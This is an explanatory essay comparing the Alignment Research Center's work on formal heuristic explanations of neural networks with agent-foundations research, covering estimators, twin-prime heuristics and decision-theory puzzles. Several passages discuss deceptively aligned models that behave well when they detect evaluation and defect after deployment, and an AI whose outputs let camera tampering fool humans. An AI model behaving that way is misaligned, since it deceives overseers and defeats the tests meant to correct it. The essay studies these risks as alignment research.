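# Is formalizing heuristic explanations of neural networks easier than building a theory of agency?

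## What are the two research programs, and what could "easier" mean?

AI alignment is the study of how to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that try to do what their operators want. Most researchers in the field run experiments in which they train a system, test it, and change the training when the system misbehaves. A smaller number work on mathematical theory, because they doubt that testing will be enough once AI systems are more capable than the people checking them.

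The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, wants a mathematical language for explaining why a neural network behaves as it does, so that an algorithm can predict what the network will do in cases nobody has tried. Researchers in agent foundations, a program that developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want a mathematical theory of how agents reason, choose, hold goals and trust their successors. Proponents of ARC's program think its problem is easier because the target is narrower and partial results already exist. Skeptics reply that a mathematical theory of explanation is just as open a problem as a theory of agency.

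### Neural networks and the limits of testing

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. A sentence or an image enters the network as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule such as replacing negative sums with zero, and passes the results to the next layer, until the last layer produces the output. Training sets the weights automatically, starting from random values and running the network on examples. A score called the loss measures how far the outputs are from what the developers wanted, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. After enough repetitions, the network may translate, write programs or prove theorems. The developers then have a list of weights, perhaps trillions of them, but no explanation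 of why these weights work.

Paul Christiano illustrates the gap in *Returning to ARC* (2026) with the example of a language model such as GPT-5.6 solving random math problems. Researchers can measure its success rate by testing it on a batch of problems, but they can't calculate that rate by analyzing its weights, so they can't predict which change in the problems would make it start to fail.

Counting also works poorly for rare failures. Suppose a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion. A million random tests have about one chance in a thousand of hitting such an input, while a service that answers a billion requests a day will hit one roughly every day. Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes the tests are a fair sample of what the model will meet later, which is false under deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model pursues other goals and behaves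 well in training because it expects to be checked. Jacob Hilton of ARC writes in *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research* (2024) that such a model stops being aligned when it detects clues that it has left its training environment.

Tests cannot distinguish this model from an aligned one, since both pass, and further training may not correct it. Christiano points out that AI systems already recognize when someone is evaluating them. A model that wanted the widest possible deployment would therefore look good in every evaluation, and gradient descent would reinforce whatever made it look good. Researchers disagree about how far existing methods will scale. Christiano guesses there is a 20–30% chance that they break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, while one reader of his essay replied that no current technique has any prospect of scaling further.

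The case for theory is older than today's language models. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) cite an experiment described by Bird and Layzell in 2002, in which a genetic algorithm, which searches by varying the best designs found so far, had to design an oscillator. It produced a circuit that used the board's tracks as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The search would not have found this solution on a simulated board that had only the features that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that even extensive testing is not enough if designers have only a gut feeling that the system will keep working elsewhere. They argue that designers also need to understand formally what problem the system should solve and why this system should solve it.

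### Explaining networks: the Alignment Research Center

Christiano founded ARC in 2021, according to the EA Forum's entry on the organization. He writes on his website that he ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI before that. He later worked on AI safety for the US government and returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026.

ARC's early work centered on a problem called eliciting latent knowledge. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI carries out the sequence whose forecast looks best to people. Some sequences let a thief take the diamond while the camera goes on showing one, and the predictor must represent the tampering to forecast that picture. A natural remedy is to train an extra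 part of the network, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using only cases where people are sure of the answer. But two very different reporters would get all of those cases right, so the training data doesn't favor the honest one. An honest reporter translates the predictor's information into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe, so it answers wrongly exactly when the camera has fooled the person. Christiano and colleagues look for such counterexamples on purpose. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a possible world in which it fails. If the method fails in any plausible world, the builder has to try again.

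ARC now hopes to approach this problem through explanations. If a safe diamond and a doctored camera lead to the same picture through different processes inside the predictor, an algorithm could use an explanation of the normal process to notice when the picture came about in some other way. A computer has to find and use such explanations automatically, so explanations in ordinary prose are not enough. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) rejects mathematical proof as too strict for large networks, because a proof must allow for every way in which parts of the network might interact, including ways that play no role in the behavior. ARC looks instead for heuristic explanations, which are a kind of heuristic argument. A heuristic argument gives a best estimate of a mathematical quantity without proving it, and further arguments can overturn it.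 For example, someone might guess that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros because they know of no reason to expect another figure. A heuristic explanation is a heuristic argument for why a network behaves as it does, written in a formal language that humans need not be able to read.

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer of ARC describes how the organization hopes developers will use its work. Software would monitor training, detect structure as it enters the weights, and pass that structure to an estimator, an algorithm that returns a number such as the probability of catastrophic failure. The developer would then train the model until this number is acceptably small, without waiting for the model to misbehave even once. In 2025 ARC reorganized its work around the more specific goal of outperforming random sampling, which means learning about a network's outputs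 more efficiently than by running it on random inputs (*Competing with sampling*, 2025).

### Understanding agents: agent foundations

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence entails greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think that this assumption was completely wrong, and by MIRI's own account the institute turned to alignment around 2003 and to agent foundations in 2013. Soares and Fallenstein wrote the founding agenda, which MIRI released in December 2014. It got the name "agent foundations" in 2016, when MIRI retitled the paper to distinguish this agenda from a second one it was about to pursue in parallel, according to an update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014).

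A theory of agency would give a developer something closer to a science than to a piece of software. Alex Altair, in *My research agenda in agent foundations*, compares the goal with Newton's *Principia*, which let people answer questions about moving bodies, and with the Church–Turing thesis, which did the same for the powers and limits of computers. Researchers hope to state mathematically what an agent is, then use that to work out how agents may act and how to build them safely.

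Yudkowsky defends this indirect route with an analogy in MIRI's *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a dialogue set in a world that has aircraft but no celestial mechanics. The engineers propose to point a rocket at the Moon and steer along the way. The theorists study an imaginary cannonball that circles an airless Earth, though they don't plan to fire a cannon at the Moon. They reason that anyone who could plot a Moon landing would find the cannonball problem easy, and nobody can solve it yet.

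*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) ties agent foundations to a danger that also worries ARC. A search through a space rich enough to contain agents may turn one up by accident, and that agent will have an incentive to look aligned with whatever the search rewards. Training a large network is such a search. ARC would respond by analyzing the particular network that training produces. Agent foundations researchers first want to know what optimization and agency are, because they otherwise see no principled way to run the search without producing such agents.

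MIRI no longer does agent foundations research. It put policy and communications ahead of research in 2023, and the team left in mid-2024 to continue independently. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had grown increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results in time. Work in the field continues elsewhere. Iliad's *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* invited applications for a five-day conference of about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, the third in its series.

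### Four senses of "easier"

One problem can be easier than another because it is easier to state precisely, because its solution is easier to recognize, because partial progress on it is more often useful, or because less work is needed before the results make AI any safer. A problem can have some of these advantages without the others, and much of the disagreement about the two programs comes from people meaning different things by "easier".

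Stating a problem and solving it are separate tasks, and either can be the hard part. Take any positive whole number; halve it if it is even, and triple it and add one if it is odd; then repeat. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The Collatz conjecture is the claim that every starting number eventually reaches 1. It is easy to state, yet in 2024 ARC listed it among the statements whose proof mathematicians considered out of reach. Playing a board game well, by contrast, was hard even to state as a problem. Soares and Fallenstein recall that Edgar Allan Poe, writing in 1836 about a supposed chess automaton, argued that no mechanism could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. Poe lacked a way to state the task. Claude Shannon supplied one in 1950, which was to lay out all possible continuations as a branching tree and reason backward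 from the ends. For noughts and crosses, this statement is practically the solution, since players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 orders and a computer can check them all in moments. For chess, the full tree is far too large to build, but the statement gave programmers the concepts they needed to design something practical. Agent foundations researchers believe that they are in Poe's position, still without a way to state their problem. ARC's researchers would place themselves further along, though how much further depends on whether "explanation" has a definition yet.

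ARC's position looks strongest when it comes to recognizing a solution. When a reader asked what it would mean to explain a chess-playing network, Christiano answered that the explanation should predict how often the network wins from a given position, using less computation than playing the games out. An explanation can fail this test, and Christiano reports that ARC still fails it on even the simplest trained networks. The test leaves out ARC's requirement that the estimate be mechanistic, meaning that it comes from the weights and never assumes that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior. Winer admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic".

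Agent foundations relies more heavily on judgment. Altair wants a definition of optimization that makes sense of examples as different as a ball rolling down a hill and biological evolution, and whether a definition does so can't be checked by calculation. A reader of his agenda raised this worry, asking how anyone would know that they were making real progress. But people can eventually agree on such judgments. Altair notes that almost everyone agrees that computability theory captures what an effective procedure is, though that notion was once just as vague.

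ARC can show more partial progress than research on agency can. Winer describes ARC's work on estimators as easy to divide. One academic could extend a method to another kind of network while a second tries it on Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and ARC would learn something from each case. Demski and Garrabrant split embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they act on, into four subproblems, but they warn that these are heavily entangled facets of a single problem. Altair expects even incremental results to take years. How useful ARC's partial progress is depends on how closely the solved cases resemble the ones that matter, and an estimator that works for typical random weights may fail on trained weights.

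"Easier" could also mean that less must be in place before anyone is safer. According to Winer, ARC's plan needs estimators for many kinds of computation, tools for finding structure in weights, a treatment of real-world data, and a mathematical definition of the behavior to reward, which is a lot for a program with a reputation for being narrow. Soares and Fallenstein wanted only enough of a theory of agency to build a minimal reliable system, which could then take over some of the remaining research. Timing also matters, because a correct theory cannot guide the design of dangerous systems if developers have already built them. MIRI's leaders gave up on agent foundations because of timing, not because anyone had refuted it.

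ARC studies a given network and agent foundations studies agents in general, but ARC's narrower problem is not necessarily easier. The Collatz conjecture concerns a single rule of arithmetic and is still unsolved. ARC also does not expect narrowing the subject matter to help much. Christiano thinks that explaining the mechanism of a chess-playing network, which deals with 64 squares and a short list of rules, would be just as hard as explaining a language model's.

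## What would it take to formalize a heuristic argument?

To state its problem fully, ARC needs an exact definition of a heuristic argument. Mathematicians often make such arguments and usually agree about which ones are good, but they rely on judgment rather than written rules. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) proposed starting from one step that many of these arguments share.

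### The presumption of independence

Suppose someone wants the average value of a product XY. They know the average of X and the average of Y, but nothing about how the two quantities are related. Writing E for the average, the presumption of independence is the default guess

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y].

One rule is to guess that the average of X times Y equals the average of X times the average of Y. The true average is higher than this if X and Y tend to be large together, and lower if one tends to be large when the other is small. Someone who doesn't know how X and Y are related has no reason to lean either way. When X and Y record whether two events happen (1 for yes, 0 for no), the rule multiplies the events' probabilities. An argument that links X and Y can overturn the guess at any time. Christiano and colleagues credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating the idea in essentially this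 form in 2012.

Their main example is the twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. By the prime number theorem, a number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The natural logarithm of one million is 13.8155, so about one number in 14 near one million is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability 1/13.8155², or 1 in 190.87. Applying that probability to every number below one million gives an estimate of 5,239 pairs, but there are actually 8,169.

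The two events are not independent, because x and x + 2 are either both odd or both even. Two unrelated numbers are both odd a quarter of the time, but x and x + 2 are both odd half the time, so the estimate should double. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. The probability that 3 divides neither of two unrelated numbers is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. But among any three consecutive values of x, one is divisible by 3 and another makes x + 2 divisible by 3, leaving only a third of values for which 3 divides neither number. The estimate should therefore be multiplied by 3/4. Every larger prime p contributes a similar factor, p(p − 2)/(p − 1)², which gets closer to 1 as p grows. Together these corrections multiply the naive estimate by about 1.32, to 6,917.

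Most of the remaining gap comes from a shortcut in the first step. The density 1/13.8 is accurate near one million, but smaller numbers are prime more often. Using the density 1/ln x for each x instead and adding up gives 6,247 before the corrections and 8,248 after them, within 1% of the actual count.

| Divisibility taken into account | Factor | Estimate with density 1/13.8 throughout | Estimate with density 1/ln x |
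|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 5,239 | 6,247 |
| by 2 | 2 | 10,478 | 12,494 |
| by 3 | 3/4 | 7,859 | 9,370 |
| by 5 | 15/16 | 7,368 | 8,785 |
| by 7 | 35/36 | 7,163 | 8,541 |
| by all larger primes | about 0.966 | 6,917 | 8,248 |

True and relevant facts can make an intermediate estimate worse. With the better density, accounting only for the link between odd numbers changes the estimate from 1,922 too low to 4,325 too high.

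According to Christiano and colleagues, an estimate of this kind may be wrong because of chance or because of a connection nobody has noticed. For example, the method predicts about one twin prime pair between 10,000 and 10,100, but finding none or several by chance would not be surprising. Pairs of consecutive numbers, x and x + 1, show the effect of a missed connection. The naive calculation again gives 5,239 pairs of primes below a million, and infinitely many overall with probability 1. But there is exactly one such pair, 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The probabilities from a heuristic argument account only for chance, so even an estimate of 100% can be wrong.

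Fermat's last theorem provides a less obvious example of such a collapse. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. For n = 4, treating "is a sum of two nth powers" and "is an nth power" as independent gives a 2.8% chance that a solution exists. Further considerations change this estimate to 2.3%, 1.4%, 1.7% and then 2.2%. For n = 3, however, the same reasoning wrongly predicts a solution with probability 1. An algebraic identity turns any solution for n = 3 into an infinite family of larger ones, and every large solution would have to come from smaller ones in this way. Solutions of different sizes are therefore far from independent, and if there are no small solutions, there are none.

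Such failures seem to be unusual. Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions either, but the heuristic predicts infinitely many, very thinly spread. Noam Elkies proved Euler wrong in 1988, and the smallest solution has d = 422,481. Christiano and colleagues also sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than three quarters of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because they hoped for a high number and had no formal standard for judging which arguments were convincing.

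### The heuristic estimator

A formal standard for heuristic arguments could be modeled on formal proof. A proof verifier is a program that takes a mathematical statement and a proposed proof, and checks whether the proof is valid. It doesn't search for proofs. Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator as the corresponding program for heuristic arguments. It takes a quantity X and a set of arguments π, and returns a number, G(X | π), the best guess about X given those arguments. The estimator returns a guess even with no arguments, whereas a verifier can't establish a statement without a valid proof.

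Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) give a small example in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*. The goal is to estimate the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point in the square roots of 101 through 120. With no arguments, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimator should count 4.5 for each and return 90. An argument showing that the digit for 101 is 5 should raise the estimate to 90.5. A second, showing that the digit for 102 is 4, should bring it back to 90. After twenty such arguments, the estimate is 78, the exact sum.

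In 2022 Christiano and colleagues asked for six properties:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant: G(c | π) = c.
- Estimates add up: G(aX + bY | π) = aG(X | π) + bG(Y | π), for any constants a and b.
- The estimator respects proofs. Anyone with a proof that X ≥ 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of X from falling below zero, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
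- An irrelevant argument makes no difference.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
- If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, then G(XY | π) = G(X | π)G(Y | π).

The list is partly informal, because it does not define when an argument is irrelevant or what counts as a reason to think that two quantities are related. It still rules out some simple designs, such as an estimator that returns the midpoint between the best proven bounds. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and are so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. The best proven bounds on the product AB are then 0 and 1, so its estimate is 1/2, as are the estimates for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Exactly one of these four products is 1 and the others are 0, so they sum to 1, but their estimates sum to 2.

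The authors knew of no estimator with all six properties. Their best attempt, cumulant propagation, tracks chosen correlations and sets the others to zero, but it does not respect proofs. For example, suppose that X, Y and Z each average 0, their squares each average 1, XY and YZ both average 0.9, and nobody has worked out the average of XZ. Presuming independence sets that average to 0, which makes the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² equal −1.2, although a square cannot be negative. X and Z both follow Y closely, so they must also follow each other. A better default here is to estimate the average of XZ as 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes the average of the square 0.42. When the missing information concerns larger groups of variables, the authors knew of no repair that avoids an exponential slowdown. Raising every negative estimate to zero would discard information, and in the simple version of this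 fix, the estimate of a sum would no longer always equal the sum of the estimates.

### Spurious arguments

A heuristic estimator also has to handle arguments that are true but misleading. Suppose we want to estimate the sum of a million terms, each +1 or −1, with no visible pattern. The default estimate is 0, and the true sum is probably within about 2,000 of it. Suppose also that an argument can consist of computing a single term. Someone can compute 20,000 terms and present only the 10,000 or so that are positive. Each of these arguments is correct, but together they raise the estimate to about 10,000. Presenting only the negative terms, which are also correct, would have lowered it to about −10,000.

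More evidence does not always fix this. Christiano and colleagues describe infinite sums whose terms shrink so slowly that the positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative terms alone to minus infinity, even though the total is finite. However many terms the estimator has been given, someone can push its estimate as high or as low as they like by choosing which terms to add next.

Letting an opponent reply does not solve the problem either. Suppose a third of the terms in a sum are positive, and each is twice as large as a negative term in the same place would be. The side arguing for a high total then gains more from each argument than the other side, and the estimate grows to infinity while the true sum stays finite. The problem remains even when the quantity has proven bounds. There is a quantity that certainly lies between −1 and 1, for which a sequence of true arguments can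 swing the estimate from nearly −1 to nearly 1 and back forever.

The rules must also limit what an argument may contain. In 1936 Harald Cramér modeled the primes as a random set that includes each number x with probability 1/ln x. His model misses the correction for twin primes. One possible repair is to let an arguer prove any property of the primes and then treat them as a random set with that property. But the arguer could then reach any conclusion by choosing a suitable property. Mathematicians avoid this by judging which facts are relevant, and a formal estimator would need that judgment written into its rules.

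Christiano and colleagues thought that cherry-picking was a serious problem only for badly behaved quantities. They wrote that a subtler version that worked for arbitrary quantities would "call into question the entire project of formalizing heuristic arguments". They also noted that a reasonable person would ask how the arguments had been selected, while a heuristic estimator is not given that information. This matters for ARC's plan to have software search for explanations, because a search that favors explanations with reassuring conclusions would be cherry-picking even if nobody intended to mislead.

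### The open problem

The main open problem is whether there is a heuristic estimator that formalizes the intuitively valid uses of the presumption of independence and does not also accept spurious arguments. To make this more precise, Christiano and colleagues start from a collection of examples. Each example has a quantity X, an estimate μ, and an informal argument for μ that people find convincing. An estimator handles the example if someone can rewrite the informal argument as a formal one, π, such that

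G(X | π, π₁, …, πₙ) ≈ μ for every choice of further arguments π₁, …, πₙ.

The task is to find an estimator that handles as many examples as possible.

The condition has to hold for every choice of further arguments because nobody has defined "spurious". The paper gets around this by using examples in which a large revision would astonish experts. One example is SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data into strings of 256 bits. Heuristically, a given input produces all zeros with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. Small arguments can shift that probability by a similar amount, but an argument that shifted it by 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major event in cryptography. If an estimator lets someone make such a shift easily, it has probably accepted a spurious argument. The paper also describes a plan to keep a private set of examples for testing, so that nobody could simply write the expected answers into an estimator.

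Finding a good heuristic estimator is a more definite problem than finding out what an explanation is, because a critic could refute a proposed estimator with one example it gets wrong. It is less definite than settling the Collatz conjecture, which is either true or false. In 2022 ARC could list many answers that a good estimator must give, but it had no general account of why they were right.

The paper also poses a smaller problem, which is to estimate how often a logical circuit outputs 1 when its inputs are random. A circuit combines input bits through gates such as AND and OR to produce one output bit. For one small circuit with three inputs, treating all gates as independent gives 30/64. The right answer is 1/4, and the estimate is wrong because two of the gates share an input. Arguments about circuits need no infinite sets or abstract concepts, yet the paper could not give a satisfactory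 estimator even for these. It adds that if nobody can produce coherent probabilities for circuits, nobody is likely to produce them for the statements in a complicated argument.

### Looking for a better criterion

Two years later Christiano and colleagues tried to pin down the estimator with a further requirement, that it should not be able to predict its own errors. The idea comes from probability theory. A rational person who expects to raise an estimate tomorrow should raise it today, so today's estimate should already equal the average of what tomorrow's might be. Probability theorists call this the law of iterated expectations. For an estimator with a large set of arguments Π and a smaller set Π′ taken from it, the corresponding rule is

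G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In the square-root example, an estimator given the digit for 101 returns 90.5. Its estimate of what it will return once it is also given the digit for 102 should also be 90.5.

This rule turned out to be of little help in the search for an estimator. A programmer might satisfy it by cheating, with a special instruction for questions about the estimator's own output. The rule also says nothing about simple quantities, because every equation that follows from it contains the code of G, which nobody has written yet. So the authors replaced the outer G with an ordinary average over many similar problems. Let P be a predictor, meaning some quickly computed number that carries information about the answer Y. They call an estimator accurate with respect to P if

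E[(Y − G(Y | Π)) · P] = 0.

The estimator's errors are then uncorrelated with P, so adding a multiple of P to its estimates would not reduce the average squared error. Given several predictors, linear regression finds the weighted sum with the smallest average squared error, and this sum is accurate with respect to all of them. Regression therefore seemed to offer a general way to merge arguments, and it was tried on two problems.

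One was to estimate the average product of n jointly normal variables, meaning variables whose weighted sums all follow bell curves. For four variables that each average zero, the answer is C₁₂C₃₄ + C₁₃C₂₄ + C₁₄C₂₃, where Cᵢⱼ is the covariance of variables i and j. Each term corresponds to one way of dividing the variables into pairs. For 20 variables there are 654,729,075 terms, and for large n there are too many to add up. But an argument can still supply part of the sum. For example, splitting the 20 variables into five groups of four and multiplying the groups' three-term sums gives the total of 243 terms at once.

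Merging two such partial sums is difficult. Regression requires the number of terms they share, and the paper proves that counting these is #P-hard. A fast method could also be used to count the solutions of every logic puzzle in a very broad class, which computer scientists consider out of reach. Finding the best weighting of two easily computed partial sums is therefore as hard as computing the full sum exactly, which nobody had expected to do. The paper conjectures that no other efficient way of merging them meets the accuracy conditions either. Approximate merging works when the partial sums do not overlap too strongly, but the paper leaves the general case open.

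The other problem concerned the permanent of a square matrix. To compute it, one picks an entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiplies the chosen entries, and adds up the products for all possible choices. For a matrix with rows (20, 1) and (1, 1), this gives 20 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 21. Computing the permanent of a large matrix is intractable, but the presumption of independence suggests three estimates. The first multiplies the row averages together, then multiplies the result by the number of possible choices. The second does the same with the column averages, and the third uses the average of the whole matrix in place of each row's average. For this matrix they give 21, 21 and 66.1.

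The estimates were again merged by regression, over matrices whose entries are random draws from a bell curve. For two-by-two matrices, the result is the row estimate plus the column estimate, minus the matrix estimate, plus one half. This estimator is accurate on average, but here it gives −23.6, which is impossible because a sum of products of positive numbers cannot be negative. A more natural way to merge the estimates of a positive matrix is to multiply the row and column estimates and divide by the matrix estimate. This gives 6.7, which is too low but possible. However, this formula fails the accuracy conditions.

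Christiano and colleagues saw no principled way to correct the regression once someone points out that the answer must be positive. Their criterion rejected the sensible formula and favored one that could produce nonsense, so they concluded that accuracy was unlikely to be the right standard. In 2024 ARC still lacked a formal test that would separate good estimators from bad ones, though the results do not rule out a good heuristic estimator.

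### Is a universal language necessary?

One skeptic worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he no longer believed in the agenda. He argues that although mathematicians have long used heuristic arguments, nobody has created a formal language for them as logicians did for proofs. He thinks creating one would be a revolutionary achievement in mathematics, and that ARC has made little progress compared with the size of the task.

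Christiano and colleagues at ARC recognized that the task is large, comparing it to the formalization of proof, which played a central role in modern mathematics and computer science. But they thought there might be easy progress to make, because they found very little earlier work on formalizing heuristic arguments. The closest existing methods, such as logical induction, learn from experience which predictions to trust and do not evaluate an argument on its merits. The failures of 2024 weaken the hope of easy progress, since they came from problems chosen for being simple and natural.

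Another critic, a mathematician who spent about three months at ARC on a work trial, at first objected to the goal itself because he saw logic and statistics as separate subjects that ARC was trying to force into one. The twin prime argument uses both, but he thought it didn't need a joint theory, just as DNA doesn't need a theory that unites chemistry with information. He later said publicly that he had been wrong to dismiss the idea. The no-coincidence principle, the belief that surprising regularities have reasons, changed his mind. Suppose a circuit never outputs a string of zeros, though a random function almost certainly would. The reason might be a logical fact about one part of the circuit, a statistical fact about another, or a combination of the two, so a full account of such reasons needs both subjects.

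He withdrew only part of his criticism. He still thinks that any sufficiently ambitious version will fail, because some true statements have no proof and because cryptography can hide the reason for a circuit's behavior from anyone without the key. He also considers the twin primes largely a distraction, and doubts that there is one correct presumption of independence. In his view, someone has to work out mathematically, for each circuit, whether two of its parts behave independently. He doesn't see this as a reason to give up, and points to equations in whole numbers. They can encode any statement of logic, so no method solves them all, but mathematicians still have good methods for many of them. He advises ARC to spend less effort on universal questions and more on particular kinds of systems.

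ARC has made the universal language a lower priority, without abandoning it. One of its researchers has described a more limited goal, which is to develop a framework well enough to apply it convincingly to neural networks. Christiano and colleagues had already sketched a version of this in 2024, treating a heuristic argument as a statistical model of the numbers inside a network as it runs. Such a model would not have to accommodate every argument that a number theorist might offer about primes. By 2026 ARC was looking for estimators that would need no arguments when a network's weights are random, and would need an explanation only for the structure that training adds.

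This answers the objection that ARC must first revolutionize mathematics, but the technical obstacles remain because the two test problems were not specific to number theory. The product of normal variables was chosen because it contains the main difficulty in estimating the average output of any circuit that adds and multiplies. An estimator for such circuits still has to combine partial information about quantities that depend on each other, and ARC's general criterion for doing that had failed.

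## What must a theory of agency settle, and what has been settled?

ARC could at least list the properties that a heuristic estimator should have, but agent foundations has no agreed list of this kind for a theory of agency. The best-known substitute is the set of open problems in Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency*. The paper starts from the best existing theory of an ideal agent and examines what goes wrong when the agent is part of the world it acts on.

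That theory is Marcus Hutter's AIXI. An AIXI agent exchanges actions, observations and rewards with an environment that could be any computer program. It gives a program of length ℓ the weight 2^−ℓ, so simpler environments count for more, and it discards programs that contradict its observations. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Demski and Garrabrant compare the agent to someone playing a video game. The player sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, can hold every possible game in mind, and is never part of the game. AIXI is uncomputable, so it could not exist inside any of the environments it considers.

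### Four problems for an agent inside its world

AIXI plugs each possible action into a function and picks the one with the best result. An embedded agent has no such function. Its choice is one more fact about the world, and since it will make only one choice, it is unclear what "the result of the other choice" refers to. Choosing is harder still when other agents can predict the agent. Suppose Alice draws a high or low card at random and may show it to Bob, who knows how she reasons. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, showing it costs nothing, while hiding it leaves Bob at 1/2 and costs her 25 cents. But if Alice always shows low cards, a hidden card must be high, and hiding one costs her a dollar. Showing low cards therefore costs 50 cents on average, while always hiding costs 25. Under updateless decision theory, which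 Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent does whatever it would have committed to before learning which situation it is in, so Alice correctly hides every card. But that requires foreseeing every possible situation, which an agent smaller than its world can't do.

An agent cannot store an exact model of a world that contains the agent. This is a problem for Bayesian learning, which shifts weight toward the hypotheses that predict best, because its strongest guarantees assume that one of the hypotheses is true. If none is, the agent's predictions still do nearly as well as those of its best hypothesis, but its beliefs may oscillate forever and its estimate of a simple average may be arbitrarily bad. The world may also react to the model. If builders read a map of a half-built road and then build something other than what it shows, no map can be accurate. An ideal Bayesian also knows every consequence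 of its beliefs, while a real agent has logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about facts that follow from what it knows but that it has not worked out.

An agent that builds a smarter successor, or expects to learn, has to trust reasoning it can't reproduce. It also has to pass on its goals, and any measurable proxy for a goal tends to diverge from the goal when optimized hard (Goodhart's law). Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is a partial remedy. It picks at random from the top fraction f of a trusted range of options instead of taking the best one. If the proxy overstates the value of the trusted options by at most c on average, it overstates the value of the chosen option by at most c/f on average, or 100c when f is 1%. Nobody has said where the trusted range should come from, and a quantilizer has no particular reason to build successors that also quantilize.

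The remaining problem is that parts of an agent may acquire goals of their own, as may happen when developers search for a working system by trial and error. Demski and Garrabrant simplify the problem to a case about programs that should print only 1s, where a single 0 is a catastrophe. Some programs print 1s for a very long time before their first 0. The longest such wait among programs of length L grows faster than any computable function of L, so no practical amount of testing can rule out a late 0. Someone who could understand the program could settle the question sooner by reading it.

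### The five-and-ten problem

The trouble with choices appears even when the agent knows everything about its situation. An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own source code and the code that determines its payoff. It spends some time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take $5 I get x, and if I take $10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. With enough time to search, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5, although one would expect it to find none.

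Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets $0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds it, sees that 5 is greater than 0, and takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent takes $5 and gets $5.
3. The second half is true as well, because the agent does not take the $10. In standard logic, an "if" sentence with a false condition is true whatever comes after it.
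4. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's proof system can establish this from the source code.
5. By a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, a system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P.
6. P therefore has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

Every step is valid, but the sentence about the $10 is true only because the agent never takes the $10, and the agent never takes it because it has proved that sentence. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* illustrates the mistake with a simpler agent, which would much rather drink coffee than destroy itself but follows the rule "if I can prove that I will destroy myself, I do so; otherwise I drink coffee". By Löb's theorem, it destroys itself. The mistake is to treat a proof that one will do something as a reason to do it, and the original agent's rule contains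 the same mistake in a less obvious form.

A better search rule helps only in easy cases. An agent could accept any proof about the two bills, try short proofs first, and take whichever bill it proves is worth more. It would take the $10, because the honest proof is very short. But if a more complicated program with the same behavior sets the payoffs, the honest proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly does, so the agent finds the spurious one first.

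Probability does not remove the difficulty either. An agent certain that it won't take the $10 gives that action probability zero, so the formula for the action's expected payoff divides zero by zero. A small chance of hardware failure makes the formula usable, but the answer may be absurd. An agent that always turns left might conclude that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and that turning right must therefore be a disaster. Acting at random occasionally would let the agent learn what happens when it takes the alternatives, but only when it takes them unpredictably. Suppose an agent applies to be a security guard, and the employer can read its source code. One random theft may go unpunished, but the employer would not hire an agent with a policy of stealing.

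*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a dilemma for such agents. An agent that goes along with any proof about its own next action is open to spurious proofs, but one willing to defy such proofs faces the troll bridge problem, in which a troll destroys a bridge if the agent crosses it because of inconsistent reasoning. A similar use of Löb's theorem then leads the agent to conclude that crossing always ends badly, so it never crosses.

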